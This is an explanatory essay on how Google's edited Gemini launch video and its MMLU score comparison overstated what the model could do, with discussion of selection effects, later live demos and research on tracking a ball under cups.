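The day after the launch, Chris Anderson, who organises the TED conferences, wrote on X that he couldn't stop thinking about the video. He thought it was not crazy to expect that within the next year "a fledgling Gemini 2.0" could attend a board meeting, read the papers, listen to everyone and make intelligent contributions. He asked whether that would count as AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work). Grady Booch, the engineer who also criticised Vinyals, replied, "You've been deceived, Chris," Assembly reports.

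Anderson's bold forecast doesn't prove that anyone misled him, but it assumed that Gemini could already watch and listen, which Google had not shown.

A capability claim is a statement, explicit or implied, that a model can do a given task under given conditions. People often leave out the conditions. "Gemini can follow a ball under cups" could mean any of these:

1. Gemini has produced the right answer once, with help in the prompt.
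2. Gemini produces the right answer reliably, including for people outside Google.
3. Gemini does it live, from speech and moving pictures, and quickly enough for a conversation.

The video and the prompts on Google's blog together support the first claim for most of the activities the blog covers. For the duck drawing, viewers have only Google's word that the outputs were real. Anderson's board meeting would require both reliability and live interaction. The video is weak evidence of reliability, because Google chose which answers to show, and no evidence of live interaction.

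### Performance and competence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, had described this kind of leap years earlier. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) distinguishes performance, success at a specific task, from competence, the broader ability we would expect in a person who succeeded at it. One example is software that correctly labels a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who can do that can also point to the baby and tell a baby from a grotesque collage of body parts. Brooks argued that the software of the time could do neither.

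That software is long out of date, but the reasoning still applies. In a later essay, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) discusses, Brooks traced the mistake to our habit of using performance at one task to judge wider abilities, which works well with people. A person who can name a game from three silent gestures can almost certainly follow a conversation too. Google's video encouraged viewers to judge Gemini in the same way by giving it spoken lines that included jokes and changes of mind.

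The video shows Gemini succeeding at about a dozen different activities, which is better evidence of competence than success at one and fits Google's stated aim of showing the model's range. The strength of this evidence depends on how many failures Google left out.

### How selection weakens the evidence

Selection means showing successful outputs and leaving out failed ones. Google's researchers "picked the best interactions" for the video, according to Assembly, but Google did not publish how many attempts they made.

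The cup shuffle shows why the number of attempts matters. Someone guessing at random among the three possible swaps is right one time in three. A guesser fails all *n* independent attempts with probability (2/3)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ. That is 33% for one attempt, 70% for three, 87% for five and 98% for ten.

Suppose a viewer wants to know whether a model follows the cups or only guesses. If the model had a single attempt, a correct answer is three times as likely from a perfect tracker as from a guesser. If it had five attempts and the company showed the best one, a perfect tracker would always succeed, but a guesser would succeed at least once 87% of the time. The ratio falls from 3 to about 1.15, so the viewer learns almost nothing about whether the model is guessing.

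Selection weakens the evidence less when a lucky guess is unlikely. A person might act out any of thousands of films in charades, so a handful of hidden attempts would not easily explain how Gemini arrived at *The Matrix*. Selection most weakens the evidence from scenes with only a few possible answers, such as the cups or the choice between two cars.

A company can also try different prompts until one works. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) gives an idea of how much this can help. It tested 21 models on several wordings of each question. When the median model failed a question from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it got that question right under at least one other wording 64% of the time. When it answered correctly, it got the question wrong under at least one other wording 18% of the time. A correct answer to one carefully chosen prompt is therefore weak evidence of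 what users will get when they phrase the question their own way.

Reliability is still a problem for much stronger models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four closely related ones. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They got at least one question right in every family, but got all four right in an average of only 85.8% of families.

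Much of that drop is arithmetic. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right each time would get four in a row right about 89% of the time. The researchers also built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the failure rate is probably higher than it would be on easy questions overall. Even so, a company with four tries per family could film any of these five models succeeding at every kind of task in the test, and viewers could not tell that the model sometimes fails some of them. Visual perception, the subject of Google's video, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

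### The same fault in a benchmark score

Google's launch material also included a comparison in which the two models had different amounts of help. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Google announced a score of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, just above the 89.8% it gave for human experts, and set it beside 86.4% for GPT-4. Google's technical report on the first Gemini models gives both models' scores under both methods:

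| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 reasoned answers per question, combined | **90.0%** | 87.3% |

Google's headline comparison took Ultra's score from the second row and GPT-4's from the first. Under the heavier method, the model reasons through each question 32 times. If enough of the answers agree, the most common one counts, and otherwise the model's direct answer does. This is a legitimate way to get better answers from a model, and it counts every question, unlike picking the best clips for a video. But the comparison was flawed because it used a different method for each model. Ultra led GPT-4 by 2.7 points when both used the heavier method and trailed it by 2.7 points when both used the simpler one.

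Google labelled the methods beside the scores and published all four figures, so readers of the report could work this out. They could not do the same for the video, because Google did not publish the full prompts or the failures.

### Could the conversation have taken place live?

Less than a week after the launch, the programmer Greg Sadetsky, who posts videos as Greg Technology, remade part of the video with OpenAI's GPT-4 Vision, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. According to his project page, *Sagittarius*, speech recognition in the web browser handles the spoken questions. GPT-4 Vision worked with still images, so the program presumably sent it pictures from the camera. If so, the model received much the same kinds of input as Gemini had, but software supplied them during the conversation, whereas Google's staff had prepared Gemini's beforehand.

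Android Authority's *YouTuber uses GPT-4 Vision to do Google's Gemini demo actually in real-time* (2023) describes GPT-4 recognising hand signs, a drawing and a game played with the hands. It calls the result slower and less polished than Google's video. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-4V user remade Google’s deceptive Gemini AI demo without editing cheats* reports a noticeable gap between each question and the reply. Sadetsky also published the code. Tom's Guide's *YouTuber recreates 'faked' Google Gemini video* describes a test in which the code took minutes to install and the program identified hand gestures, a coffee cup and a book, including the book's title and author.

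The recreation shows that a halting live conversation about simple pictures was possible in December 2023. It doesn't show that a model could follow continuous action, and the coverage of it mentions no cup shuffle or map game. It also doesn't show that Gemini would have failed. Android Authority wrote that GPT-4 had accomplished "what Gemini couldn't do in its video", but Google hadn't tried a live conversation in that video, and the recreation tested a different company's model. Sadetsky later let users connect the same program to Gemini.

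Four months after the launch, Gizmodo's *Google's Gemini Demo* judged the abilities in the video "still nowhere close to reality". That verdict was out of date by May 2024, when Google's *Gemini breaks new ground with a faster model, longer context, AI agents* introduced Project Astra, a prototype assistant that can see and talk. VentureBeat's *Google takes on GPT-4o with Project Astra* reports that in one video Astra recognised objects, explained code on a whiteboard and told the user where they had left their glasses.

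This time Google stated, on Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* page, that it recorded all the demonstrations "in one continuous take, in real-time". Such a take rules out cut pauses and questions dubbed in afterwards, although a company can still film many takes and publish the best. Google also let journalists try Astra. A writer for Digital Trends was impressed by a ten-minute session that included a drawing game, but was not allowed to film it. OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o live the same month, and BGR thought the model appeared able to do what Google had staged in December.

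Engadget's *Project Astra, Google's vision for a universal AI assistant* reported in 2025 that some of this work had reached Gemini Live, the voice mode of Google's assistant, which had recently gained some multimodal abilities. So Google was broadly right about where its products were heading. But a viewer in December 2023 who thought the video showed what Gemini could already do would have been at least months too early.

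### Following the ball

The cup game was one of the two scenes that Olson thought went beyond what other AI models could do, and researchers have since tested the same skill directly. In *MET-Bench*, Cohen and Mooney (2026) told models which of three cups hid a ball, then gave them ten swaps, either as text ("1 swap 2") or as pictures of the cups changing places. Random guessing would score 33%.

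OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is newer than any model in the 2023 launch, scored 98% with text and 37% with pictures when asked to think step by step. It identified the swap in each individual picture perfectly, so its difficulty was in keeping track of the ball across pictures. When it first wrote all the swaps down as text and then followed the ball from those notes, it scored 98% again.

This makes the help in Google's published cup prompt look more important. The prompt's worked examples described the earlier swaps and the ball's positions in words, which was much of the work that GPT-4o could not do from pictures. The comparison is loose because Google's test required only one new swap, while Cohen and Mooney's required ten.

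Newer models that reason at length before answering have largely closed this gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 100% with both text and pictures, and GPT-5.2 scored 99% with pictures.

Moving footage was much harder. In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) made 12-second animations in which three identical cups or cards changed places five times, and no single frame revealed either the target or the swap. Gemini 3 Pro scored 34%, about the same as guessing. It often gave a plausible list of moves that included swaps that never happened.

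Liu and Lee also found that an older test overstated models' ability. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on that test's full set of cup videos, but some of the cups were transparent or looked different from one another, and some videos had no shuffling. On the videos with three identical, opaque cups and at least one swap, it scored 31%.

AI can learn to do this task. Liu and Lee trained an open model, Molmo2, to write down the target's coordinates every half second before answering, and it scored 91%. Their results date from March 2026 and don't cover models released since, and nobody ran this test on the Gemini of 2023. Still, if a leading model could do no better than chance more than two years later, the first Gemini probably couldn't have followed a live shuffle the way the video suggests. The scene that seemed to set Gemini apart therefore has some of the weakest evidence behind it.

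### The effect on trust

TechCrunch accused Google of making people doubt its other claims about its models. Some readers did become more cautious. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Google DeepMind releases Gemini* had recommended the video as "fun and impressive", but early on 8 December its author added a note calling the video "potentially misleading". A commenter there wrote that much of the demonstration was "not consistently candid" about what Gemini could do.

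BGR's *Google's amazing Gemini AI demo was a big fake* went further and found the episode unsettling in a company "I want to trust with the safe development of AI". The worry has some merit, because outsiders often depend on a developer's own account of its safety tests too. But a marketing team's editing is weak evidence of how a company's researchers report test results, and the reports themselves are better evidence of that.

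These are the reactions of a few people who follow AI closely. They don't show how much trust the wider public lost in Google, or for how long. To measure that, researchers would have to compare people who learned how Google made the video with similar people who did not, and ask both groups about claims unrelated to Gemini.

The episode also doesn't show that AI companies' claims are generally false. People remember it because the video was prominent and a journalist exposed it, so anyone who judges the whole industry by it is making a selection error of their own. Estimating how often companies exaggerate would require a sample of claims that nobody had picked for being wrong. Even in this case, the outputs appear to have been real. The episode does justify asking, for each new claim, how much of it people outside the company can check.

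### What outsiders can check

| Evidence | What outsiders can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Edited video | The answers on screen | Full prompts, failed attempts, real delays |
| Public model | Its answers to their own questions, as often as they like | Whether the company's demonstration used the same version and instructions |
| Independent test | How often the model succeeds on a fixed set of tasks | Whether the tasks resemble real use |
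| Machine-checked proof | Every logical step | How many attempts failed and how much people helped |

Releasing a model to the public is the easiest remedy for selection, because users see its failures too. At launch, the public could not check the scenes in the video this way. A test is more systematic, but how far it can be trusted depends on who runs it and what they release. Kelly and colleagues, who work for Google, tested its models alongside competitors' models. They published a leaderboard and about a fifth of the questions, so others can check part of the work. Liu and Lee, of the National University of Singapore, released their code and data.

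Machine-checked proofs are unusual because showing only the successful attempt doesn't weaken the main claim. Kelly and colleagues mention an example from 2026, OpenAI's AI-assisted and formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. The number of failed attempts doesn't affect the result, because a theorem needs only one correct proof and a computer has checked this one.

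Anyone judging how reliably AI can solve such problems would need to know about the failed attempts. A proof checker can't determine how much of the work people did.
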